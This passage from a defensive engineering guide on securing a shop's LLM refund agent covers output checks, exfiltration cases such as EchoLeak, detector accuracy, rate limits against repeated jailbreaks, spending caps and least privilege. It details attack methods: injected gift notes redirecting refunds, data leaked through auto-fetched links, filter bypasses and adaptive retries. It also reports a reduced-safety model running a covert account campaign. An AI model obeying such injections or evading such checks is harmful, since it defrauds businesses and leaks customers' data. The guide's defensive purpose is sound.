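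The shop has a smaller version of the same problem. A customer who wants ten small refunds can ask for each in a new chat, on a different day or from a different account. To detect this, the shop has to keep records across chats and add up refunds by customer, delivery address and payment card. Its testers should include at least one attack in which every chat, even read in full, looks like ordinary customer service.

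## Checking outputs before they take effect

Output validation checks what a model produces or proposes before software shows it, sends it or carries it out. An attacker may manipulate the agent over many chats, but the shop loses nothing until the agent produces something that takes effect, such as a refund request, a message or a link. The check only compares that output with what the shop permits, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker persuaded the model.

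OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* says that anyone who controls a model's prompt can influence its output, so passing that output unchecked to other software gives users indirect access to that software. OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user, which means validating its output and encoding it for the place where it will appear. In the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list, this risk fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop of any entry, according to the security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. The entry now explicitly covers text sent to a terminal, as well as display software that fetches images or links automatically. The ranking still depends mainly on a community vote, so tenth place is weak evidence that an agent with a refund tool can do without these checks.

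### A refund proposal, field by field

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. While looking up the customer's orders, the agent also reads the gift note on a parcel that a stranger sent to the same customer. The note contains an injection, and the agent proposes the following refund:

| Field | Proposed value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order | 73102 | Passes form and ownership |
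| Amount | £42.50 | Passes form and values |
| Reason | Damaged on arrival | Passes form and values |
| Pay to | A bank account mentioned in the gift note | Fails origin and destination |
| Message | An apology with a link to an outside website | Fails origin and destination |

**Form.** Code compares the proposal with a schema, which lists the fields an output must contain and the type of each. The order number must have five digits, the amount must be a positive sum in pounds, and there must be no extra fields. This proposal passes. The code should reject any proposal that fails, without guessing what the model meant. A form check catches garbled output, but it won't catch a fraudulent refund that fits the schema.

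**Values.** The customer paid £42.50 for the lamp and has had no earlier refund on it, so the amount is within range. The code has to take the upper limit from the order database, because an attacker could raise a limit taken from the conversation by lying about the price. The reason also passes, because it is on the shop's list of allowed reasons.

A valid order number may belong to another customer, so the code looks up who placed order 73102 and compares that account with the one logged in to the chat. Here they match. The code must get the logged-in account number from the login system rather than the model, because the model could have copied a number from the conversation.

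A refund to a thief's bank account has now passed three kinds of check. The origin check looks at where each value came from. The software around the agent tracks whether each piece of text came from the customer, the shop's database or the gift note. The bank account and the link appear only in the note, so the code rejects both.

A value's origin is hard to check reliably because a model can reformat the value, and a simple text search may then fail to find its source. Requiring a trusted source for every value is therefore safer than rejecting only the values that the code can trace to an untrusted source. The customer shouldn't count as a trusted source for every value, since the customer may be the attacker.

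The shop sends refunds only to the payment method used for the order, so a destination check would reject the bank account, whoever supplied it. Since only one destination is acceptable, the developers could delete the field and have the refund code look up the original card. An attacker then couldn't use the model to change where the refund goes. The check would also reject the link, because the shop's agent has no reason to send customers to other websites. The developers could let the agent choose from a few named pages, such as "returns", and have code insert the address.

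When an online shop shows a customer a message written by a language model, the customer's browser may treat some characters in it as formatting or program code. The shop's software encodes these characters so that the browser shows them as ordinary text. This prevents cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in someone else's browser. The right encoding depends on where the text is going, since text that is harmless on a web page can still be dangerous in a database command. For the same reason, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling* advises developers never to run model output automatically in a command shell.

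Once a proposal passes, the code must carry out exactly the version it checked, so that the agent cannot edit it after the check.

Testers can try all of these checks without running the model. They assume an attacker has full control of the model, write bad proposals, and feed them directly to the checking code. For example, they might request a £42.51 refund on a £42.50 order, or use an order number from another account. One run per case is enough because the code, unlike an LLM, always returns the same result for the same proposal and records. Testers should also include valid proposals to make sure that legitimate refunds still go through.

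### A false story that passes every check

Now suppose there is no gift note, and the customer makes up a story that the lamp arrived broken. The agent proposes refunding £42.50 to the original card, the message contains only an apology, and every check passes.

The checks compare a proposal with the shop's records, which can show whether an earlier refund arrived but not what condition the lamp is in. The shop could ask for a photograph or require the customer to return the lamp first. Either would stop some fraud but make more work for honest customers, so the shop might do it only for expensive items.

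Human approval is less useful when the reviewer can only read the same chat than when they can get new information, for instance by phoning the courier. The shop will probably have to accept that some lies succeed, as it would with human support workers, and limit how much they can cost.

### EchoLeak

A false refund for the lamp costs the shop at most £42.50, and the shop may get the money back. But disclosing data can't be undone, as UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* lecture slides emphasise, so checks on outgoing data have to run before anything leaves the system.

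Data can leave through channels that developers don't think of as ways to send it. A web address can contain private text, and the site's owner can read the whole address in the server's logs. If an attacker gets a model to write such an address, the text leaks when any software opens it. Many chat windows open addresses automatically to load images or preview links.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the flaw of that name in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing an injection. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and write an answer that included a web address with private data in it. The employee's software then fetched the address while displaying the answer, without anyone clicking it.

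Microsoft had three safeguards that might have stopped this:

- A classifier looked for injections in incoming text, but the email read like ordinary business correspondence.
- A filter removed external links from answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link.
- A content security policy, which lists the sites a browser may load material from, blocked unknown sites. But it allowed a Microsoft service that would itself fetch material from other sites.

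The link filter and the content security policy were both deterministic. They failed because their rules were narrower than the goal of keeping private data inside the organisation. The filter checked how a link was written, and the policy checked only the first site the data went to.

Researchers at Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before public disclosure in June, and said it had no evidence of exploitation. The vulnerability database entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), classes it as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that other software uses. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, higher than NIST's 7.5, partly because Microsoft judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products.

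Testers who read only an agent's answers will miss leaks like this. *Silent Egress* (2026) studied an agent that automatically previews web addresses, and found that an attacker could make it send unintended requests about 89% of the time. In 95% of the successful attacks, checks on the visible answer found nothing wrong. Checks on the network traffic detected the attacks and raised no false alarms in the control runs. The shop's testers can do the same by adding an invented customer with a unique name to the test database, then searching all outgoing traffic for that name. They should search across requests as well as within each one, because an attacker can split the data across several requests.

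### Safe URL

ChatGPT defends against this kind of leak with a check called Safe URL. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted websites wasn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's. A strict list would also block much of the web, and people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them.

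Safe URL checks the exact URL instead. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public URLs in an index and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent fetches a URL automatically, software looks for it in this index. If the URL is there, it existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's private data, so the agent may load it. If it isn't, the agent has to try another site or the user has to approve the link. If an attacker adds someone's home address to a link, the resulting URL almost certainly isn't in the index.

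The check also interrupts some useful links. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a car search whose web address contains "London" because the user lives there. The link helps the user but also reveals where they live to the search company. A rule can't determine whether the user wants to share this, so it makes sense to ask them.

OpenAI says only that Safe URL aims to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself. The page at an approved address can still contain false information or prompt injections. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper that some leakage remains possible, and a security researcher discusses this in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. If an attacker has many pages in the index, the agent's choice of which one to open can convey information. A choice among 1,024 pages conveys ten bits, roughly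 two letters. Stealing a document this way would be very slow, but a single choice is enough to reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question about someone's health.

Embrace The Red suggests making such leaks harder by preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. The post also warns that a good check protects only the products that use it. An earlier version of OpenAI's check, for example, was missing from the macOS and iOS apps.

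### Fixed rules and attack detectors

Safe URL never has to decide whether a web page is malicious. A detector does, and its verdict depends on how the attack looks.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested several defences on a simulated agent that held a made-up secret and could send data to one trusted host. GPT-4o, now an old model, never leaked the secret in 200 trials of ten types of plainly worded attack. When the attacker's web page presented the same leak as a routine technical requirement, the most effective wordings succeeded 100% of the time.

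A list of permitted destinations stopped every attack. Two of the attacks used a host whose name resembled the trusted one. They worked on GPT-4o in 40% and 70% of trials, but code that requires an exact match rejects the similar name. The list would also block legitimate messages to any host not on it, so it suits agents that need only a few destinations.

Rahman and Kim also tested a guard that undid some common disguises and then searched outgoing text for the secret. Secrets in an encoding the guard didn't cover got past it every time. Telling the model not to reveal the secret "in any form" cut the attack success rate from 31.9% to 0%, but with an instruction that listed forbidden behaviours and omitted that phrase, the rate was 48.8%. These rates apply to older models making a single decision, and newer models may do much better, whereas the destination list would work equally well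 with any model.

The shop still needs detectors for outputs that it can't write a rule for. It can't use a list of allowed values to check whether a reply is abusive or promises an unapproved refund. But the developers can reduce the amount of free text that the detectors need to check. For example, code can write the sentence that states the refund amount, using the figure from the approved proposal.

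### How many alarms are right

Chen and colleagues used *BrowseSafe++* to test how well models detect injections when asked to look for them. Each attacked page has a clean copy that is otherwise identical, so a detector cannot score well by recognising the topic or layout. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 score of the general-purpose models, but it wrongly flagged 13.82–15.10% of harmless pages, depending on whether it read them as HTML, Markdown or an accessibility tree (the outline that browsers provide for screen readers).

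The test contained equal numbers of attacked and harmless pages. On HTML, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 91.10% and false-positive rate of 14.32% imply that it caught about 96.5% of the attacks. Real browsing contains far fewer attacks. If one page in 1,000 is attacked, a million pages would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacked pages | 965 | 35 | 1,000 |
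| Harmless pages | 143,057 | 855,943 | 999,000 |

Only 965 of the 144,022 alarms are right, or about 0.7%. In general, if a share b of pages is attacked, and the detector catches a share t of attacks and wrongly flags a share f of harmless pages, the share of alarms that are right is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are right depends mostly on the false-positive rate, f. Catching every attack would barely raise that share from 0.7%. For half the alarms to be right, f would have to fall to about 0.1%.

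The same calculation shows how much other detectors differ. The second column follows from the published accuracy and false-positive rates on HTML, and the last column assumes that one page in 1,000 is attacked.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.35% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.03% | 2.0% |
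| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.32% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 20.99% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.32% | 0.4% |

BrowseSafe-Guard is a small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on the paired pages, partly by rewarding it for scoring each attacked page higher than its clean copy. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, against at least $18.95 for the frontier models. But its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, and Fomin's experiments showed that detectors often do worse on unfamiliar data. The table may also overstate false-positive rates for ordinary browsing, because most of the harmless pages are copies of ones that a classifier or a list of suspicious patterns had picked out, so they may contain more text that resembles an attack.

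A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful. In the example, about one in 24,000 of the unflagged pages is attacked, compared with one in 1,000 overall. That improvement applies to attacks like those in the benchmark, and an attacker who adapts to the detector will get more attacks through.

How tolerable the false alarms are depends on what happens after each one. If the shop blocked every flagged page, users would lose one harmless page in seven. If people reviewed the alarms, they would read about 149 pages for each real attack. The shop could instead require a person to approve any refund proposed later in a chat that raised an alarm. Most false alarms would then have no effect, because most chats don't end in a refund.

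Detectors also need to receive a page in the same form as the agent does. When models were given Markdown instead of HTML, their detection rates for three types of attack were 13.69 to 15.91 percentage points lower, even though the Markdown still contained the full injection. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score fell from 78.43 on its best text format to 37.53 on screenshots. A detector that scores well on a page's HTML may therefore offer little protection to an agent that uses screenshots.

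### Models that detect an injection and still follow it

A model can follow an injection even if it is able to recognise it. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify a page and, in a separate run, to carry out a user's task on the same page. Another model judged whether the agent's reply or tool calls had followed the injection. In 74.15% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in the classification test.

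That figure could be high simply because the models flagged most attacks. Their accuracy and false-positive rates on Markdown, the format used for this comparison, imply that they flagged about 79% of attacked pages on average. They therefore flagged the injections they followed nearly as often as injections in general, which suggests that detecting an injection did little to help a model resist it.

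GPT-5.5 flagged the injection but still followed it on 1.97% of pages, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so about ten times as often. Llama 3.1 8B both missed and followed the injection on 18.95% of pages. Rahman and Kim found a similar gap between detecting an injection and resisting it, on a smaller scale. A dedicated detector flagged all of their reworded attacks with no false alarms, but GPT-4o followed several of them.

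One likely explanation is that the two tests give the model different jobs. A model classifying a page checks it for signs of an attack, while an agent searches it for whatever will help finish the task, and a well-written injection can look like part of that task. Testers therefore need to run the agent to measure its resistance, even if its model is an excellent detector. If the shop uses the same model for both jobs, it should run the detector as a separate call and send the verdict to the code that controls refunds. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt instead would leave the decision to the model that may already be following the injection.

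## Limiting attempts and repeated actions

A customer who tells the shop's agent a false story about a broken lamp can reword it if it fails a check, or tell another one the next day if it passes them all. The usual remedy is a rate limit, which caps requests or actions over a period, per account or in total. Limiting requests, such as messages to the agent, slows an attacker's search for something that works, while limiting actions, such as refunds, caps the damage once the attacker has found it. The shop needs both limits because an attacker might send 200 messages before getting one refund, or get 200 refunds with a single message.

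### Success over repeated tries

As in the calculation for the clean catalogue run, k independent tries that each succeed with probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

None of the attacks in the shop's 600 catalogue cases succeeded, but a success rate of up to 0.5% is still plausible. At 0.5%, an attacker has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 39% chance in 100. Limiting each account to ten tries would therefore reduce the risk from any one account, but an attacker who opens 20 accounts would get 200 tries and a 63% chance of success.

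Even resending exactly the same text can work. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old and small model, without any jailbreak. None succeeded with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request, half of the requests produced at least one answer that an LLM judge counted as harmful. The true figure may be lower, because some of the answers were incoherent and the judge had 100 chances per request to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that safety tests report cumulative failure over repeated tries.

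### Why the formula overestimates repeated attacks

CAISI, part of NIST, tried each attack 25 times on the five injection tasks whose average success rate was 57%. The average rose to 80%, whereas the formula predicts almost 100% for p = 57%.

The formula fails here because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half the cases always succeed, a fifth never do, and the remaining 30% succeed 23% of the time on each try. The average success rate is then 57% on the first try and 80% after 25. The easy cases succeed on the first try, so later tries go mostly to cases that are harder than average. Request limits affect only the middle 30%, because extra tries don't change the outcome of the other cases.

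Later tests on stronger models show the same flattening. Several come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs attack competitions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. The figures for Opus 5 come from the system card, or test report, that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

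| Agent's model and test | Success per try | Tries | Formula | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five injection tasks | 57% | 25 | 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |
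| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The formula is nearly right when both p and the number of tries are small, as in the last row. There, limiting the attacker to one try instead of 15 reduces the success rate by a factor of 12. For Opus 4.5, going from 100 tries to ten only about halves the success rate. Strict request limits therefore help most when the agent is already hard to attack.

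How difficult an attack is also seems to depend largely on the task, whichever model the agent uses. Chen and colleagues ran a separate search against each of seven browser agents, and attacks succeeded against all seven on 284 of the 1,024 tasks. That is roughly nine in ten of the about 314 tasks on which attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent.

The flattening has at least one exception. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), repeated attempts on a very small open model were close to independent. The best kind of attack worked about half the time, and resending a single prompt ten times raised success to 93.6%.

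### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

A tester can't afford thousands of tries on every case, but an attacker with a script may make them on one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the result from a smaller test. They let each harmful request have its own success probability, and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries N, the share of requests that have fallen is then approximately

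1 − C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. Under the simple formula, the share of requests still standing shrinks exponentially. Here it shrinks much more slowly, as a power of N, because some requests have a success probability close to zero. The smaller α is, the more of these stubborn requests there are.

Their method used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. A rough estimate needs success rates at only two numbers of tries. For Opus 4.5, 66.4% of attacks were still failing after ten tries and 37% after 100, so the tenfold increase in tries multiplied the share still failing by about 0.56. If the next tenfold increase had the same effect, about 79% of attacks would succeed within 1,000 tries.

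Which of two attacks succeeds more often can also depend on the number of tries allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing characters in the prompt worked less often than the ADV-LLM attack when each had one try, but more often when each had 15. A test that allows only one try may therefore misidentify the most dangerous attack.

How effective a defence appears also depends on whether successes are counted per attempt or per scenario. On Opus 5's coding test, adding a detector that inspects tool results cut the success rate per attempt from 2.68% to 0.39%, a fall of 85%. The number of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts fell by less, from 27 of 40 to 11. Buyers often can't see this difference in published results. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic published results for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google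 and Meta published no results by number of attempts.

### Attackers who learn between tries

Feng and colleagues assume that attackers learn nothing from failed attempts. When attackers do learn, their success rate can rise faster than the simple formula predicts. In the browser tests by Chen and colleagues, the success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 0.49% on the first attempt to 65.23% within 64 attempts, compared with the 27% given by the formula.

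*IterInject* (2026) revises an injection after each failure, using feedback from the agent. Across four models, it succeeded in 635 of 992 cases, and the starting text was enough in only 19 of those. The first success took about three tries on average, ranging from 1.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 6.21 for GLM-5.1. A limit of ten tries would probably have stopped few of these attacks.

So the formula can be wrong in either direction, and the shop shouldn't use it to set a request limit. Its testers can instead run the adaptive search against the agent and count how many attacks succeed within each limit they are considering. In the shop's earlier test, lowering the limit from 50 attempts to ten reduced successful refund attacks from three of eight to two.

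### What to count and what to do at the limit

A limit on the number of messages, the most obvious choice, treats talkative customers and attackers alike. Limits based on other counts are more selective, but each has its own gap in coverage.

| What the limit counts | What it restrains | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages | Any long search | Attacks that need few messages |
| Refusals and flagged messages | Visible failures | Failed attempts that look innocent |
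| Tool calls | Bulk lookups and repeated actions | One very harmful call |
| Money | Total loss | Leaked data |

The period over which attempts are counted matters as much as the number allowed. If a daily limit resets at midnight, an attacker can use one day's allowance at 23:59 and the next day's two minutes later. A rolling window, which counts attempts over the previous 24 hours at every request, prevents this. A short window catches scripts that send hundreds of messages a minute, and a long one catches people who come back every few days.

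Limits per account stop one customer from using up everyone's allowance, but an attacker can raise their combined limit by opening more accounts. A limit on the total across all accounts holds however many the attacker has. But an attacker can exhaust it on purpose, and then honest customers can't get refunds either.

When a customer reaches a limit, the software could block them, hand the chat to a person, ask them to verify a payment card, or add a delay that doubles after each refusal. If the delay starts at one minute, an honest customer who is wrongly refused once waits one minute, while an attacker refused ten times in a row waits about 17 hours in total on that account.

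### The support agent's greatest daily loss

Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant failed. Even if those attempts were a fair sample of what an attacker might try, a success rate of up to 0.05% would still be plausible. At a rate of 0.05%, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 further attempts. Willison thinks training has made such attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. Action caps are a way to follow that advice without knowing the attack success rate, because they apply even if every attack succeeds.

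As first built, the support agent could refund any order in the shop's database. If 9,000 orders averaging £40 were still refundable, the shop could in principle lose £360,000. Its developers now have the refund code enforce three caps:

| Refunds the agent can issue alone | Cap |
| --- | --- |
| One refund | £50 |
| All refunds to one customer in any 30 days | £150 |
| All refunds to all customers in any 24 hours | £1,000 |

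Staff handle any refund that would exceed a cap, so the shop can lose at most £1,000 in any 24 hours through refunds the agent makes itself. An attacker would need at least seven accounts to take that much, because six can get only £900 between them. The output checks also limit each refund to what the customer paid and send it to the original card, so each account must have made genuine purchases.

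On an ordinary day, the agent pays out about £400 in legitimate refunds, leaving at most £600 for a thief. The worst case is still £1,000 a day, because the thief might claim refunds before customers do. If nobody noticed, the loss could reach £30,000 in 30 days, though that would take 200 accounts. An alert when refunds pass £700, the most the shop paid on any day last year, would give staff a chance to notice sooner.

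The customer who wanted £200 in ten small refunds now gets seven refunds of £20, and the eighth request goes to staff. A daily cap per customer would not have stopped this plan if the requests came on ten different days.

The £1,000 figure depends on how the developers write the code. If two £50 refund requests arrive together and the code checks both against the same remaining £50, the agent may pay £100. To prevent this, the code has to reserve the money before it pays. Testers can check this by bypassing the model, submitting 100 valid proposals at the same moment, and then adding up the payments in the ledger.

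The cap also excludes losses from any false claims that staff approve from the queue. If the developers later let the agent send vouchers or replacement parcels, their value has to count towards the same total. Caps protect data poorly, because a cap of ten order lookups per chat still lets the agent reveal ten strangers' addresses.

### Where request limits do little

A request limit works only if the shop can tell who is making the attempts and the attacker has to make them on the shop's system. Attackers can get around both requirements.

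Attackers can open more accounts, and software can increasingly do this for them. In a simulation for its system card, Anthropic had a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run a covert social-media campaign. The model could create or acquire accounts, and the simulated platforms banned some of them and imposed rate limits. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios. The scores cover the whole campaign, and such a campaign may be harder to run on real platforms, but the results suggest that account bans don't necessarily stop an automated attacker. The fully trained models refused the task.

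An attacker can also practise on an imitation of the agent or on a similar model, and arrive with text that works. The attack program behind Opus 5's coding results had trained on earlier Claude models before it attacked the newer ones. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5, so a limit of one try would have stopped only about one in ten of them. With the detector running, 18.21% of attempts succeeded. Anthropic calls this threat model highly permissive, because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios that the test used.

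The same results show that a strict limit on attempts can help. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts but still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios within 200 tries, compared with all 40 for Opus 5. The two models look almost equally weak when an attacker has 200 tries, but Sonnet 5 would be much safer if the attacker had only one or two.

Gradual persuasion may need only a handful of polite messages, which fit within any limit that ordinary customers could live with.

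Finally, an attacker who plants text doesn't send the requests. Anthropic points out that the same malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. Suppose the support agent also read product reviews, and a malicious review worked 0.5% of the time. If 1,000 customers asked about that product, about five chats would be hijacked, and the chance of at least one would be 99.3%, assuming the chats are independent. Limits per account wouldn't help, because each request comes from a different, honest customer. The shop's software could instead record which documents the agent read before each refund proposal, and stop automatic refunds after several proposals that follow the same review. The £1,000 cap would apply in either case.

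### Noticing repeated probing and linking accounts

Failed attempts leave evidence, which is an advantage that a fixed limit doesn't use. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of detection. A simple model shows how much this could be worth. Let d be the probability that the shop notices a failed attempt and blocks the attacker before the next one. The attacker's run ends in either a success or a block, and the probability that it ends in success is

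p / (p + d − pd)

With p = 0.5% and d = 5%, the attacker succeeds 9.1% of the time, even if the shop sets no other limit on attempts. With d = 1%, the attacker succeeds 33% of the time. Both figures assume the shop blocks the person. If it blocks only the account, and the attacker has 20 accounts that the shop doesn't connect, the success rate at d = 5% rises from 9.1% to 85%. Linking accounts may therefore help more than improving the detector.

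The shop can link accounts that share a payment card, delivery address or device, or that send similar messages. An attacker can change most of these fairly easily. The payment card is probably the best signal for refund fraud, because the refund has to go back to a card the attacker can use. It doesn't help against someone who only wants to read other people's orders.

Linking accounts takes time, even for a large provider that sees far more traffic than a shop. After detecting the 2025 espionage operation that used Claude Code, Anthropic needed ten days to determine its full extent. A thief with seven accounts could reach the shop's daily cap well before such an inquiry ended, so the cap can't depend on detection.

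The shop's testers can measure d and how well the shop links accounts themselves. They give the outsider from the adaptive test 20 accounts with different names and several shared cards, and don't tell the staff who watch the alerts. The report should state how many attempts the outsider made before the first alert, how many accounts the shop then linked, and how much money had left the shop by that time.

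### Customers who look like attackers

Every limit also affects some honest people, mostly those with the worst problems. A customer in a long dispute sends many messages, and an office manager whose delivery of 40 gifts arrived broken needs more than £150 back. Linking accounts makes this worse, because families and students in halls share addresses.

Limiting the number of flagged messages, rather than all messages, avoids interrupting most harmless users. At a false-positive rate of 1% per message, waiting for three flags instead of one would cut the share of harmless 20-message chats interrupted from 18% to 0.1%, if the errors are independent. They often won't be, because a customer whose complaint resembles an attack will probably keep describing the same complaint. Waiting for three flags also lets an attacker make two flagged attempts in every chat without being interrupted.

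Before introducing a cap, the shop can test it on last year's records to see how many more cases staff would have to review. If 12 customers had claimed more than £150 within 30 days, staff would have had 12 more cases, which is a small increase. If 1,200 had, the shop would need a higher cap for customers with a long purchase history, and it would have to include that higher cap when calculating how much an attacker could take using a stolen or patiently prepared account.

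## Restricting what the model can read and do

Because caps protect data poorly, the shop also has to prevent the support agent from accessing other people's orders. A scoped permission does this by limiting the agent to the data and actions its task needs. Security engineers call this principle least privilege, and they applied it to staff accounts and ordinary software long before LLMs. It suits agents because it limits what a successful attacker gains, even with a technique that no catalogue contains.

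### Cutting the support agent's access

The developers first list every tool the agent can call and everything each tool returns. For each item, they ask whether the agent could still help customers without it.

| Tool | Access as first built | Access the task needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read messages | Every customer's messages | The current chat |
| Look up orders | Every field of every order, through a database login that can also edit them | Status, items and dates of the current customer's orders, read-only |
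| Issue refunds | Any order, without approval | The current customer's orders, within the caps |

Giving the agent less data can also remove routes for attack. Most customers ask where a parcel is, and the agent needs only a status and a date to answer. But the original lookup tool returned the whole order, including the gift note, so even these chats exposed the agent to text that a stranger might have written. The developers move gift notes to a separate tool, which the agent calls only when a customer asks about a note.

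Next, they limit lookups to the logged-in user's account. The model can no longer supply a customer number or search by name. Its request specifies only "orders", and the software adds the account number from the login system before querying the database. In the shop's adaptive test, the informed attacker obtained details of a stranger's order on six of eight requests. If the new code is correct, no wording can make the tool return those details. Testers can confirm this without the model by logging in as one invented customer and requesting another's order through the tool.

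According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take, so security teams must verify on whose behalf it acts. Gifts complicate authorisation for the shop because both the buyer and the recipient have a claim on the order. The recipient may need the delivery date but shouldn't see the price or the buyer's address, so the developers have to set permissions for each field.

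The developers also separate reading from writing. Once the agent has read a gift note, it has no refund tool for that session. If the customer then asks for a refund, the software opens a new session that has the tool but not the note, and passes it only an order number and one of eight listed reasons. A hijacked agent could still choose a false reason, but a choice among eight carries only three bits, too few to encode a command or a bank account number.

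Finally, a person should approve any action that the shop can't undo, such as sending a customer's data to another company. Who that should be depends on who the attacker is. If instructions hidden in a gift note have hijacked the agent, the customer can notice an action they didn't request, so a confirmation button outside the chat may be enough. A member of staff has to decide if the customer is the one lying, since the customer's confirmation is then useless.

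### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole cryptocurrency worth $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. They used one of its internal AI tools during the attack. Binance published its first detailed account on 3 November. Reuters summarised it in *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars.

The campaign began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. But by then the attackers had learned about the engineer's job and colleagues, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September, a second engineer went through several rounds of interviews with a company that didn't exist, then downloaded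 a coding test containing malware.

On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. They took 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, in the first four minutes. The transfers continued for nearly four hours. AsiaOne reports that Binance lost time because it had to build new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations.

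The news reports don't say what the AI tool was for, which systems it could reach or whose credentials it used, or whether the attackers injected a prompt or operated the tool from the compromised computer. In late November, Binance's co-chief executive Yi He said the theft might be linked to overly broad access rights granted when the company introduced internal AI tools. InternetUA's *Binance пов'язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), which relays this from Yahoo Finance, adds that Binance hasn't established the final technical cause.

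If Yi He is right, least privilege could have made the step on 20 October harder. A tool that acts only with its user's rights would have given the attackers no more access than they already had as the second engineer. They might still have found another way to reach the wallet developers. Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026) quotes Richard Teng, the other co-chief executive, as saying that the theft "was not a single mistake or a single breach". In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the AI tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

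Slow revocation matters to the shop too, so its testers should time how long staff take to withdraw the agent's refund rights, including from sessions already running.

### From sources to sinks

Source-and-sink analysis looks for dangerous combinations of an agent's tools, which a list of the tools doesn't show. OpenAI uses it for ChatGPT. It defines a source as a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both, so the shop's testers write down every path from a source to a sink and ask what interrupts it.

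| Source | Sink | Possible harm | What interrupts the path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer's message | Order lookup and reply | A stranger's details leak | Lookups bound to the login |
| Customer's message | Refund | The shop pays for an invented fault | Nothing, though caps limit the loss |
| Gift note | Refund | A refund nobody requested | A separate session and the customer's confirmation |
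| Gift note | Link in the reply | The customer's details leak | The check on links |
| Gift note | Text of the reply | The customer believes something false | Nothing |

A table like this goes out of date whenever someone adds a tool. If the agent could read product reviews, the shop would have a new source and three new paths to check.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

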